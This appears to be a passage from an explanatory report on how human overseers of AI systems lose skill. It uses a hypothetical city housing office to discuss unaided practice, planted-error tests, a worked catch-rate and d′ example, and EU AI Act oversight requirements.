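Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practice on a simulator if manual control was impractical. A simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge also recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

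The city could do this cheaply by having caseworkers write every tenth decision themselves. Some indirect evidence suggests this would help. The students Dai trained to judge AI feedback item by item also revised better without AI, and requiring people to take a position before seeing the AI's text generally protected their ability to write without it. None of those studies followed people who oversee AI as part of their job, and nobody knows how much practice is enough.

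The claim that nothing makes up for the loss is therefore the weakest of the four premises. It assumes an employer that does nothing, so the argument works better as a warning than as a prediction. But employers have reasons to do nothing. Practice takes time now, while lost skill goes unnoticed as long as the AI performs well. In the *Cognitive Debt* model, each period without a failure makes people think failure is less likely, so they rely on AI more as they become less able to cope without it.

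The city could test the remedy in a year-long trial. It would randomly choose half its caseworkers to write every tenth decision without the AI assistant, then compare each group's scores with its starting scores.

### How an organization could measure its overseers

The best time to start measuring is before an organization adopts an AI system, because that gives it a baseline for each person. An office that already uses AI can still measure changes from now on, but it won't know what its staff have already lost.

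Regular unaided tasks show whether overseers can still do the work. The office could use the randomly chosen holdout tasks described earlier and have someone mark the results without knowing who wrote them. Work done with AI is a poor substitute for this test. When Wu and colleagues used people's performance with AI to predict their later performance, the predictions were too high for those who had asked for hints and too low for those who hadn't.

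Planting errors in drafts tests overseers on their actual job. Someone inserts known mistakes into a few drafts and corrects any the overseer misses before the decision goes out. The mistakes should include omissions as well as wrong facts. But Bainbridge warned that if an organization artificially raises a machine's failure rate, operators stop trusting the machine. In one study Bainbridge cites, operators performed worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer. Planted errors should therefore be rare, and caseworkers should be told afterward which ones were planted. A separate test session would avoid this loss of trust, but people probably read more carefully when they know they are being tested.

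For a sample of files, caseworkers can record a decision and a few sentences of explanation before seeing the AI's draft, which shows what they think before the AI influences them. The office can then count how often they abandon a correct decision for an incorrect draft, and track whether their explanations become less detailed over the years. Writing the explanations also gives caseworkers practice, so the measurement itself slightly affects their skill.

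### A catch rate that falls from 80 to 65

Suppose the city plants 100 errors in January and its caseworkers catch 80. A year later it plants another 100 and they catch 65, so the number they miss has risen from 20 to 35. If the AI makes a serious error in 40 of every 1,000 drafts, and caseworkers catch real errors as often as planted ones, the number of bad decisions that reach applicants has risen from 8 to 14 per 1,000.

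Chance could account for some of the fall:

> margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 100 + 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 100) = 0.12

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 3 to 27 percentage points. A real decline is likely, but it could be small or very large. The city should also swap the order of the two sets of errors for half the caseworkers, in case one set is harder.

Next, the city needs to know how often caseworkers object to passages that are fine. This table gives two possible results. It uses d′, the measure introduced earlier of how well people tell right from wrong, here calculated from the passages that caseworkers flag:

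| | January | A year later, if false alarms stay the same | A year later, if false alarms fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors flagged | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| Sound passages flagged | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| d′ | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

If false alarms fall to 4%, the caseworkers can still tell good passages from bad ones as well as before, but they have become more willing to let passages through. Telling them what they missed might help with that, but writing practice might not. If false alarms stay at 10%, the caseworkers have become worse at telling good passages from bad ones, and the unaided tasks would help show why. Caseworkers who still decide files well on their own probably know the rules but are reading the drafts less attentively, while those who now decide badly may have forgotten the rules.

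The city still can't attribute the drop to the AI system without a comparison group. If a second group of caseworkers kept writing every tenth decision and their catch rate fell from 80 to 76, the lack of writing practice might explain the remaining 11 of the 15 points. But with 100 planted errors per group in each test, the confidence interval around those 11 points runs from about −6 to 28, so the difference could be chance. With 400 errors, it would run from about 3 to 19. Few offices could plant that many without making the system look unreliable, so several cities would have to pool their results.

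A lower catch rate also doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions. If a new version of the AI makes errors in only 20 drafts per 1,000, caseworkers who catch 65% of them let 7 bad decisions through, one fewer than in January. The city might reasonably accept that. But if the housing rules then changed and the system got 100 drafts per 1,000 wrong for a month, the caseworkers would miss 35 of them, compared with 20 at their January catch rate.

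### What the law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act sets specific requirements for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and services. The housing system would probably count as high-risk, but a chatbot that helps someone write ordinary office emails would not.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand what it can and can't do and detect when it goes wrong. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. They must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

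Recital 73 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority". Recitals explain a law and aren't binding on their own, but Article 26 gives the organization that uses the system a similar duty when it assigns people to oversight.

None of these provisions requires anyone to test whether overseers have kept their skills. "Competence" could be read as a continuing duty, which would make it hard for a city to ignore a fall from 80 to 65 on its own tests. Overseers can also be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it. In the film-quiz experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with money at stake still followed wrong answers most of the time.

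AI developers and researchers haven't paid much attention to the problem either. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. They also found little about it in developers' technical documentation.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as the housing system, and the later one to AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules. Organizations that haven't yet handed work over to AI could use the delay to record how well their staff judge cases unaided, since they can't collect that baseline afterward.
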